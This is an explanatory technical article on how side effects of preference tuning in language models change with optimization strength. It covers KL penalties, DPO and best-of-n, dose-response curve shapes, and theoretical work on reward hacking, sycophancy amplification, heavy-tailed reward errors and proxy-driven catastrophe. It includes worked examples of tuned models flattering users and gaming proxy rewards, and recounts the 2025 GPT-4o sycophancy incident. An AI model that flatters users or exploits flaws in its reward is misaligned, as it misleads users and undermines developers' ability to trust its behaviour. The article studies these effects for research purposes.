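# How the side effects of preference tuning change with optimization strength in language models

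## How preference tuning works and how its strength is measured

Preference tuning is a late stage in building a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare alternative answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then use those judgments to shift the model towards the preferred kind of answer, or to choose among the answers it produces. This usually makes the model more useful, but it also tends to change traits that nobody scored, such as how varied its answers are, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, whether it corrects a user's factual errors, and whether it declines harmless requests. These side effects may grow, jump or reverse as developers optimize harder. A plot of a side effect against at least three strengths of optimization is a dose-response curve, like the plots pharmacologists make of a drug's effect against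 its dose.

### From base model to reward model

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and generates text by sampling one token at a time. It therefore defines a probability distribution over whole answers y to any prompt x. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it π(y|x). Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

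*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard recipe for preference tuning. The team started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers. They trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt in a set of 33,000; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer in each pair the contractors preferred. In the last step, the SFT model, now called the policy, answered prompts from a set of 31,000. The reward model scored the answers in place of human judges, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted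 the policy to score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The reward model turns comparisons into scores by way of a formula from the 1950s, the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer depends only on r₁ − r₂, the difference between the two answers' rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant that gave the contractors' own example answers an average reward of zero.

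The scores are limited by the quality of the human judgments behind them, which are noisy. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group about 70% of the time. The score is therefore only a proxy reward for the quality people care about, the true reward. Over some range, the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimization. In the course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on, whereas an overoptimized model does well on the proxy even with new prompts, because the fault is in the proxy.

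### The penalty on drift

RLHF does not simply maximize the reward. The usual objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, is to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and β is the KL penalty weight. KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far the tuned policy has moved from the reference policy:

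KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* illustrates it with a new policy that samples from the old one until an answer lands in some acceptable set. The KL is then minus the log of the probability that a single sample lands there. Keeping only the better half of the answers gives a KL of 0.69 nats, and keeping only the best one in a thousand gives 6.9.

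In practice, programmers estimate the KL one token at a time. For each token the policy writes, they take the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. These differences add up along the answer, so a shift of 0.02 nats per token, too small to notice in any one word, comes to 6 nats over 300 tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having the penalty. A reward model is reliable only on answers like those it trained on, and without restraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective also has an exact solution:

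π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, take the reference policy and multiply the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose one answer's reward exceeds another's by 1. With a penalty weight of 1, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of 2.7. With a weight of 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and with a weight of 0.1 it is about 22,000. A small penalty weight is therefore strong optimization.

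### Two shortcuts: DPO and best-of-n

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this solution can be rearranged to give the reward, r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z term, which takes a great deal of computation, cancels. The probability of a human preference can then be written entirely in terms of the policy and the reference policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on that expression, raising the relative probability of preferred answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Lambert's lecture shows recent open models, including Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, with an SFT stage followed by a DPO stage.

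DPO limits drift only implicitly, by including the reference policy in its loss, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. The loss uses the probabilities of answers already in the dataset and never samples from the tuned model, so drift in nats has to be measured separately.

Best-of-n involves no training. The program draws n answers from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model, and shows the user the top one. This method is crude but works well. OpenAI found that best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browsed the web, though perhaps partly because making 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites.

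### Four measures of strength

Studies of side effects state the dose in one of four ways. The most general is the KL divergence itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plot their results against its square root, d = √KL, because KL behaves like a squared distance: going twice as far costs about four times as many nats. A second measure is the number of training steps, where a step is one update of the model's weights. The third is the KL penalty weight, and the fourth, for best-of-n, is n. (Some experiments instead vary the share of one kind of training data, such as safety examples. That changes what the training rewards more than how hard it pursues the reward.)

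For best-of-n the dose in nats follows from n by a short calculation. Rank every answer the reference policy could give by its reward, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. A single draw lands anywhere on that scale with equal chance. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The KL is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u works out at −1/n. So

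KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL (nats) | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

Each doubling of n adds a little under 0.69 nats, so best-of-n optimizes only mildly unless n is very large. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats in tasks such as summarization before the true reward began to fall. Matching that with best-of-n would take about 60,000 samples for every answer shown.

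*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which papers had quoted as exact for years, is only an upper bound. The calculation above treats the ranking as continuous, which in effect assumes that the same answer never turns up twice. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However large n becomes, selection can at most pick the better answer every time, which gives a KL divergence from the original model of log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a second derivation of the same expression, also as a bound.

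The formula's error is small when every answer is improbable, as with a paragraph of free text, and large when a few answers have most of the probability. For prompts like "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula quite inaccurate even when n was about 20. A best-of-n study that uses the formula on short factual questions will therefore tend to overstate its optimization strength.

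### Why the measures do not convert

There is no table for converting reinforcement learning steps into an equivalent n for best-of-n sampling, and KL divergence from the reference policy does not provide a conversion. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in reward; Lambert puts the ratio at about ten to one. Best-of-n only re-ranks answers the reference policy already gives, so nearly all its drift from that policy raises reward. Reinforcement learning builds each step on the previous one and can drift in ways that do not. Some changes to a policy add KL without changing the reward at all, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal for very few nats. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare methods, a point OpenAI summarizes as "not all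 nats are equal". Plotting against the proxy reward brought the two methods closer together, though not onto one curve.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* pairs the best possible policy within a KL budget of Δ with best-of-n at n = exp(Δ), so a budget of 3 nats corresponds to n of about 20. This pairing is for an ideal policy, and an actual PPO run may fall well short of one.

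The number of training steps is also hard to use as a measure of optimization strength. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues saw KL from the initial policy grow roughly with the square of the step count. With a strong enough penalty, KL levels off. In their setup, the penalty had much the same effect as early stopping because the true reward depended on the KL reached and not on how the policy got there, although they warn that this may depend on the settings of the run. Even without a penalty, PPO limits how far each update can move the policy. The effect of a given number of steps also depends on learning rate and batch size, which differ between laboratories.

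The penalty weight β alone does not determine optimization strength, because the exact solution depends only on the ratio of reward to weight, r/β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the weight, so two teams using the same weight with reward models on different scales are optimizing at different strengths. Some teams also adjust the weight during training. *ClaHF* (2026), which adapts RLHF to text classification, raises and lowers it to keep the KL near a target, a technique that goes back to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. In such runs, the target sets the optimization strength, not the weight.

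The symbol β has different meanings in different papers. In the papers by Rafailov and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, β is a penalty weight that multiplies the KL term, so a larger β means weaker optimization. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) multiplies the same term by 1/β, so β is a tilt strength and a larger value means stronger optimization. In the paper by Gao and colleagues, β is a fitted coefficient that governs how quickly the true reward bends downwards. "Side effects rise with β" can therefore mean opposite things in different papers, and writing "penalty weight" or "tilt strength" instead avoids the confusion.

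### What makes a side effect unmeasured

A side effect is unmeasured when it changes a quality that neither the reward nor the choice of checkpoint tracks directly. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from one point in training; developers usually save many and release one.) Some qualities fall almost automatically outside the reward because a reward model scores one answer at a time. Output diversity, for example, depends on how much many answers to the same prompt differ. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, also has to be measured over many answers, for instance by checking whether claims made with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time.

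Truthfulness is a harder case because the reward partly measures it. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to consider whether an answer was truthful and whether it might do harm, but during training, helpfulness to the user came first when the criteria conflicted. Truthfulness and harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluation. Contractors can also reward only the truths they recognize. A fall in accuracy under stronger optimization therefore means something different from a fall in diversity, since the reward favored accuracy at least weakly.

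Whether a quality counts as measured also depends on what developers check outside the reward. According to Lambert, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 chose to release a checkpoint with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over others that did best on chat benchmarks, so mathematics influenced the choice of model whether or not the reward measured it. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that RLHF had lowered scores on several public language benchmarks, and they greatly reduced the drop by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

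Developers sometimes release a model without measuring a side effect of its tuning. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that validated almost anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, who draws on OpenAI's post-mortem, a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had overpowered the main rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt off, but no evaluation used in the decision to deploy measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

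### The shapes a curve can take

A dose-response curve may be gradual, with the side effect moving steadily in one direction as optimization gets stronger. It may have a threshold, staying flat up to some strength and then changing sharply. Or it may change direction, so that mild tuning improves a quality and strong tuning damages it, or the reverse. The shape matters when choosing a strength. On a gradual curve, one can estimate the effect of a small increase in optimization from the effect of the previous increase, but that estimate is unreliable near a threshold. Where mild tuning improves a quality and strong tuning damages it, the best setting for that quality lies between the two.

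Most published comparisons measure a model only before and after tuning, which doesn't show how a side effect changes in between. For example, if a model refuses 5% of harmless requests before tuning and 15% after, the rate may have risen steadily, stayed at 5% until the last tenth of tuning and then jumped, or climbed to 40% and fallen back to 15%. Even if the two rates are equal, the side effect may have appeared and then disappeared. A third measurement distinguishes these possibilities only if it is taken at the right strength, and telling a true threshold from a steep slope takes several measurements close to the jump.

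The shape of a side-effect curve also depends on which measure of strength is on the horizontal axis. In a run without a penalty, for example, a side effect proportional to √KL is roughly a straight line when plotted against training steps, but rises fast and then flattens when plotted against KL. Changing the axis in this way keeps the strengths in the same order, so it can change how steep a curve is but not whether it changes direction. Claims about thresholds, which depend on steepness, therefore need more care than claims about peaks.

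The vertical axis can be more misleading. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that reports of language models suddenly acquiring abilities at a certain size can come from how the tasks are scored. If a task counts as solved only when every token of the answer is right, and each token is right with probability p, the chance of solving a task with a ten-token answer is about p¹⁰. As p rises in even steps from 0.5 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%, which looks like a sudden gain. In the same way, a steady loss of skill looks like a sharp drop followed by a level stretch near zero. A small test set makes the distortion worse, since 100 questions are too few to measure a rate much below 1%. Multiple-choice grading has a similar effect when it gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability.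 On a two-option question, a fall in that probability from 55% to 45% changes the score from full marks to zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities earlier researchers had marked on the large benchmark BIG-Bench appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. When they rescored the LaMDA model family with the Brier score, which uses the squared error of the model's probabilities, the sudden jumps in its scores disappeared.

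The same arithmetic applies to tuning strength as to model size, and several of the side effects discussed here are yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model refuses a request. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, writes the rate of such an outcome as the probability that a hidden continuous score Z exceeds a cut-off τ. If Z follows a bell curve across prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that starts 3 units below the cut-off, then equal one-unit increases in the mean raise the measured rate from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%.

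Real thresholds may still exist. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that a metric may be smooth because it measures the wrong thing. Token edit distance, one of the metrics Schaeffer and colleagues preferred, counts answering 2724 instead of 9724 as a one-token error, though the answer is off by 7,000. The survey also collects cases in which jumps remained under continuous metrics. In one, Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of fact-rich documents into a large body of web text. Below a critical share, the model memorized essentially none of the facts, even after thousands of repetitions, and the transition appeared in the continuous training measure as well as in test scores. That experiment concerned pretraining, but it varied a share of the training data, much like varying the proportion of safety examples in preference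 tuning.

Another study in the survey, by Zhao and colleagues in 2026, trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on synthetic tasks, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of a run. Near the critical size, the runs split into a cluster that failed and a cluster that succeeded, and the probability of success rose smoothly with size. Most dose-response studies of language models have the compute for only one or two runs at each strength, so an abrupt change in their curves, or the lack of one, may be due to the seed.

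## Theory: which shapes the curves can take

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, so one can calculate how a trait of a model's answers should change with optimization strength before training anything. With t for the tilt strength (the inverse of the KL penalty weight), that solution, the ideal tuned policy, is

π_t(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(t · r(x, y)) / Z_t(x)

Here Z_t(x) is the average of exp(t · r) over the reference policy's answers to the prompt x.

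### The covariance formula

Take any trait g that one can score on a single answer within a finite range, for instance 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it does not. The tuned policy's average of g equals the reference policy's average of g · exp(t · r), divided by Z_t. Subtracting the reference policy's average of g leaves

(average of [g · exp(t · r)] − average of g × average of exp(t · r)) / Z_t

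The numerator is the definition of a covariance, so

change in g = Cov_ref(g, exp(t · r)) / Z_t

Shapira and colleagues proved that, for every prompt and every optimization strength t, tuning makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with exp(t · r) among the reference policy's answers, where r is the reward. This correlation depends only on the reference policy and the reward model, so at moderate strengths a researcher can estimate it by sampling from the untuned model.

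When t is small, exp(t · r) is close to 1 + t · r and Z_t is close to 1, which gives

change in g ≈ t · Cov_ref(g, r)

For a yes-or-no trait that a share p of the answers have, the covariance between the trait and the reward is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it. Weak tuning therefore makes the trait more common if answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it, and less common if their average reward is lower.

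The slope of the curve at any later strength is also the covariance of g and r, but under π_t, the policy already tuned to that strength. The curve turns wherever this covariance changes sign. That can easily happen, because a strongly tuned policy gives most of its probability to high-scoring answers, which may differ from the average answer.

The formula covers flattery, refusals and factual errors, which can be scored one answer at a time, but it does not directly cover output diversity or calibration.

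### A worked example

Suppose a user states a false belief. Half of the reference policy's answers correct the mistake, and the reward model gives them 1. Another 49% flatter the user by agreeing, and get 0. The last 1% flatter the user lavishly, praising their rare insight, and get 4.

Flattering answers have an average reward of 0.08, against 1 for the correct ones, so the covariance between flattery and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.08 − 1) = −0.23. Weak tuning should cut flattery by about 2.3 percentage points for each 0.1 of tilt strength, and at 0.1 the exact rate is indeed 47.7%. At a strength of 1, the three kinds of answer have weights of 0.5 × e = 1.36, 0.49 and 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.55. Dividing each by their sum gives its share:

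| Tilt strength | Correct | Plainly flattering | Lavishly flattering | All flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 35% | 5% | 41% |
| 1 | 57% | 20% | 23% | 43% |
| 2 | 11% | 1% | 88% | 89% |

Flattery reaches its lowest point, 39%, at a strength of about 0.7, and rises above its starting level at about 1.2. Someone who measured only at 0.1 and 0.5 would conclude that tuning makes this model more candid, and would expect stronger tuning to make it even more so.

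Shapira and colleagues give an opposite example, in which mild tuning increases agreement with the user but strong tuning reduces it. All the agreeing answers get a reward of 1, while the corrections mostly get 0 and very occasionally get a much higher reward.

They also point out that when the reference policy is nearly certain of its answer, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so tuning should hardly change the trait. This holds only while the tilt strength times the reward gap stays modest. In the example, lavish flattery starts at p = 0.01 and still grows to 88% of answers.

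The formula also limits how suddenly the curve can change. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no trait has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the slope of the curve is at most half the standard deviation of the rewards under the current policy. In the example, rewards run from 0 to 4, so flattery can climb steeply but cannot jump. If a curve from a real training run has a discontinuity, it comes from something the ideal policy omits, such as the training process.

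### The same calculation for best-of-n

The KL calculation for best-of-n used the fact that the winning answer's rank u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. If U(y) is the rank of an answer y by reward among the reference policy's answers, best-of-n therefore returns y with probability n · π_ref(y) · U(y)ⁿ⁻¹. The same subtraction as before gives the version that Shapira and colleagues prove for best-of-n:

change in g = n · Cov_ref(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

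The proof assumes that no two draws tie. The example has ties, but spreading tied answers evenly over their part of the ranking removes them. Plain flattery then fills ranks 0 to 0.49, correct answers 0.49 to 0.99, and lavish flattery 0.99 to 1. Best-of-n returns flattery when all n draws are plain flattery or when at least one is lavish flattery.

| n | All n plainly flattering | At least one lavish | All flattery |
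|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 1% | 50% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 3.9% | 9.7% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 0% | 47% | 47% |
| 256 | 0% | 92% | 92% |

The fall is much deeper than under tilting because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, not their size. Four draws nearly always include a correct answer, and best-of-n picks a correct answer over plain flattery whether the reward gap is 1 or 0.001.

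For the same reason, best-of-n and tilting can initially move flattery in opposite directions with the same reward model. If lavish flattery got a reward of 60 instead of 4, the best-of-n column would not change. But the average reward of flattering answers would rise to 1.2, above the reward for correct answers, so tilting would increase flattery from the start.

### Where the reward gap comes from

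Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rewards in the example imply that people prefer a correct answer to plain flattery 73% of the time, but prefer lavish flattery to a correct answer 95% of the time. In a random pair with one flattering and one correct answer, they pick the flattering one only 28% of the time, so counting such choices would reveal no problem with the data.

Shapira and colleagues show that, if the reward model can fit the preferences exactly, the gap in average reward depends on the average log-odds of those choices, not on how often each side wins. Here the log-odds are −1 in 98% of the pairs and +3 in the other 2%, so the average is −0.92, which equals the gap between 0.08 and 1. A few lopsided preferences can therefore outweigh many narrow ones. Under strong optimization, even this average no longer predicts the outcome, because the outcome depends on the top scores.

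The same paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that stops tuning from increasing agreement above its original level. In the example, that penalty is zero at a strength of 1 and about 1.05 reward points at a strength of 2, so a penalty calibrated in a mild run would be too low for a strong one.

### Four curve types, and how often a curve can turn

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) sort the possible curves for the true reward into four types. As optimization strength increases, the true reward can keep rising (monotonic improvement), rise and then fall (reward hacking), fall and then rise (reward grokking), or fall from the start (immediate decline). For reward hacking, they define the hacking threshold as the strength at which overoptimization begins. In the flattery example, accuracy under best-of-n follows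 the reward-hacking pattern, with a threshold of n = 6.

They state as their main theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the curve under best-of-n and similar methods is either monotone or turns exactly once. If this were right, it would apply to side effects too, since any bounded trait could stand in for the true reward. It would also make dose-response studies much easier, because a researcher who had found one turn could stop looking for others.

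The theorem as stated is false. Let quality be 1 for answers in the bottom half of the proxy ranking and for those between ranks 0.9 and 0.99, and 0 everywhere else. A reward model could produce such a ranking by placing long wrong answers above short right ones, thorough right answers above both, and flattery at the very top. Average quality under best-of-n is then

0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ

which comes to 0.59 at n = 1, 0.37 at n = 3, 0.71 at n = 25 and 0.007 at n = 500. The curve falls, rises and falls again.

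The proof misapplies a result by Samuel Karlin, who showed that averaging a fixed function over a well-behaved family of distributions cannot create additional sign changes. Khalaf and colleagues apply this to the slope of the curve, which they write as the average of quality times (1/n + log u), where u is the proxy rank. But that function contains n, so it changes along the curve and Karlin's result does not apply.

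Integration by parts repairs the argument. If q(u) is the average quality of answers at rank u, and q′ is its slope, then the slope of the best-of-n curve is

∫ q′(u) · (−log u) · uⁿ du

Now n appears only in uⁿ, and the rest is a fixed function with the same sign as q′. Karlin's result then implies that the curve turns at most as many times as quality changes direction along the proxy ranking. For example, if quality improves up to some rank and deteriorates above it, the curve turns at most once. In the counterexample, quality drops at 0.5, jumps at 0.9 and drops again at 0.99, so it changes direction twice and the curve turns twice.

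For best-of-n, the same condition applies to an average over many prompts, because each answer is ranked only against other answers to the same prompt. For tilting, it applies only to one prompt at a time. The curves for different prompts can turn at different strengths, so their average may turn more often than any one of them.

Khalaf and colleagues also give a rule for distinguishing the four types by the slope of quality at the two ends of the ranking. The slope at the top determines what happens at very large n, but the slope at the bottom does not determine how the curve starts. For example, if quality climbs from 0 to 1 over the lowest 5% of ranks and then declines steadily to 0, the rule predicts that average quality will rise and then fall. Instead, it drops immediately, from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.35 at n = 2.

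These errors matter in practice because HedgeTune, the paper's algorithm for choosing n, searches for the point where the slope is zero. In the counterexample, the slope is also zero near n = 3, at the bottom of the dip. The paper's experiments with trained reward models, which simulate human judgment, do show the familiar single peak.

### Heavy and light tails

Whether strong optimization eventually ruins quality depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. The error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Incomes and stock returns are standard examples of heavy-tailed quantities, while the normal distribution has light tails.

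When errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³. A policy that raises the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to its average reward, with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of an error above 100,000 to one in 10,000 adds the same 15 with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. The same gain therefore requires less divergence when it comes from larger, rarer errors, and nearly all of the policy's answers keep their original quality because they are unchanged.

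When reward errors have a light tail, a model cannot raise its average reward by a large amount with little KL divergence by occasionally producing outputs with extreme errors. If the chance of an error above x is exp(−x), raising the average reward by 10 in this way takes about 10 nats of KL divergence, and using more extreme errors does not reduce that amount.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is unreliable when errors are heavy-tailed. The proxy reward can then become arbitrarily large while quality stays at the reference level. They call this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Their theorem shows that policies with this failure exist, but not that training finds them. They think it more likely that KL and reward would both grow.

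Light-tailed error is enough for safety only if the error is also independent of quality. Then exp(t · U) splits into exp(t · V) × exp(t · X), so tilting acts on quality and error separately, and average quality never falls as strength increases. If quality has no upper limit, its average grows without bound.

If the reward model's errors are independent of answer quality, a method that favours high proxy rewards cannot push average quality below the untuned model's, however heavy the errors' tails. For any fixed error, a better answer has a higher proxy reward, so the weights the method gives to answers have a non-negative covariance with quality. With heavy-tailed errors, average quality can still rise and then fall back to the untuned model's level. Where strong optimization makes answers worse than the untuned model's, the errors must therefore depend on quality, as in the flattery example,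 where the reward model overrates one kind of bad answer.

Even an unbiased error can do damage if its size varies with quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard bell curve, and the reward model makes errors only on answers between −1 and 1, with an average of zero at every quality level. Among the highest-scoring answers, nearly all come from this noisy middle band, so quality cannot keep rising. (The paper puts the limit at 0. It is in fact 1, because answers near the top of the band need the least luck to reach a very high score.)

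To find out which case applies in practice, the team scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two open reward models. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The scores of the generated texts closely followed a bell curve, while Starling's scores on the random strings were ambiguous. A search for inputs with extreme rewards found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The chat model was so unlikely to write this text that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

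Although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, this is decent evidence for light tails in those two models. But Gao and colleagues had found that the true reward falls under strong optimization, which cannot happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

### Competition between two tails

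Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, model best-of-n on questions with checkable answers, using separate reward distributions for correct and incorrect answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. At n = 2, accuracy improves if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. At very large n, accuracy depends only on the upper tails of the two distributions.

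If both distributions are bell curves, the one with the larger standard deviation eventually wins, whatever the averages. Accuracy rises and then collapses when correct answers have the higher average reward but incorrect ones have the wider spread. The two maxima draw level at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. This point is very sensitive to the spreads. With a lead of 1 in the averages and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the wider spread is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. Two reward models that look equally good at n = 4 may therefore fail at very different strengths. Both tails here are light, so a check like that of Kwa and colleagues, which pools all the scores, would not reveal the problem.

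Yano and colleagues tested the idea on a public dataset with 10,000 answers to each problem, covering 2,878 problem-model pairs, and scored the answers with six open reward models. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, but incorrect answers often had the larger variance, a combination that produces an early gain and a later loss. They also propose a stopping rule that needs no answer key. They fit two bell curves to the scores seen so far, treat the one with the higher average as the correct answers, and stop once n passes the estimated n*.

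They sort the curves into four phases by the first step and the limit, and these match the four types of Khalaf and colleagues. But the first step and the limit do not determine a curve's shape in between. The counterexample with two turns falls at first and ends at zero, so it belongs to the phase they describe as monotonic degradation, even though its best value is at n = 25. This cannot happen if the scores of correct answers and of incorrect answers each follow a bell curve. The log-odds that an answer with a given score is correct are then a quadratic function of the score, which changes direction at most once, so the accuracy curve also turns at most once. The same argument applies to flattery or refusals if one splits the answers by that trait instead of by correctness.

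### The far end of the curve

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent capable enough to fully maximize its proxy reward. In their model, the true reward depends only on the outcome of the agent's behaviour, and the designer has conveyed limited information about it through the proxy. They compare two agents that have no information about the true reward. One acts at random and is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The other is highly competent and maximizes an arbitrary reward, which would change the world in ways nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold set between the values these two agents achieve.

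Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain. In the simplest version, each outcome is safe with probability s, and the agent can bring about any particular outcome with probability a. To have an average chance V of a safe result, the proxy needs at least

(1/a) × KL(V ‖ s)

bits about the true reward, where KL(V ‖ s) is the divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities V and s. With V = 0.5 and s = 0.001, the second factor is about 4 bits. The first is large because it is not enough to mark one safe outcome: the proxy needs a long list of alternatives in case most of them turn out to be unattainable. If a is one in a billion, the minimum is 4 billion bits, and a single preference comparison supplies at most one. (The total also includes whatever the reward model learned about human values from its pretraining text.)

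The same model allows for benefits at moderate strength. Goldilocks' Law, a theorem about this model, guarantees that some proxy and some positive tilt strength do better than the best uninformed behaviour, however little information the designer can convey. Together the two theorems suggest a curve that rises and then falls to catastrophe. But Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so the reward model a developer actually has may not help at any strength.

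For language models, the most important assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. Real reward models generalize, so Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share the same reward, and replace a with the chance of reaching any outcome in the group. They argue that this chance stays tiny, assuming that similar outcomes are attainable or unattainable together.

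That is plausible for an agent running a power grid, one of their examples. It is much less plausible for a chatbot answering a question, because the model can reach the group "politely corrects the user's mistake" on almost every prompt. If a is one half, the minimum drops from 4 billion bits to 8. The theorem therefore gives more reason to worry about agents in large environments than about chatbot answers. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a similar set-up for ordinary preference tuning and find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

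### What an ideal optimizer leaves out

The covariance result is exact for best-of-n, because best-of-n reweights the reference policy's answers as the formulas describe. For RLHF, it describes the policy that training would reach if it solved the objective perfectly. Shapira and colleagues include this idealization among their limitations, along with the assumption that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons.

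An ideal optimizer can find high-reward answers however rare they are. Suppose lavish flattery made up one answer in a billion and got a reward of 30. At a tilt strength of 1, the ideal policy would flatter lavishly more than 99.9% of the time. A training run that samples a few million answers would probably never produce one, and best-of-64 almost certainly would not. But reinforcement learning can reach such answers in stages if slightly flattering answers get slightly higher rewards and each update makes the next degree of flattery more common. A curve plotted against training steps could then stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly, although the ideal curve has no such delay.

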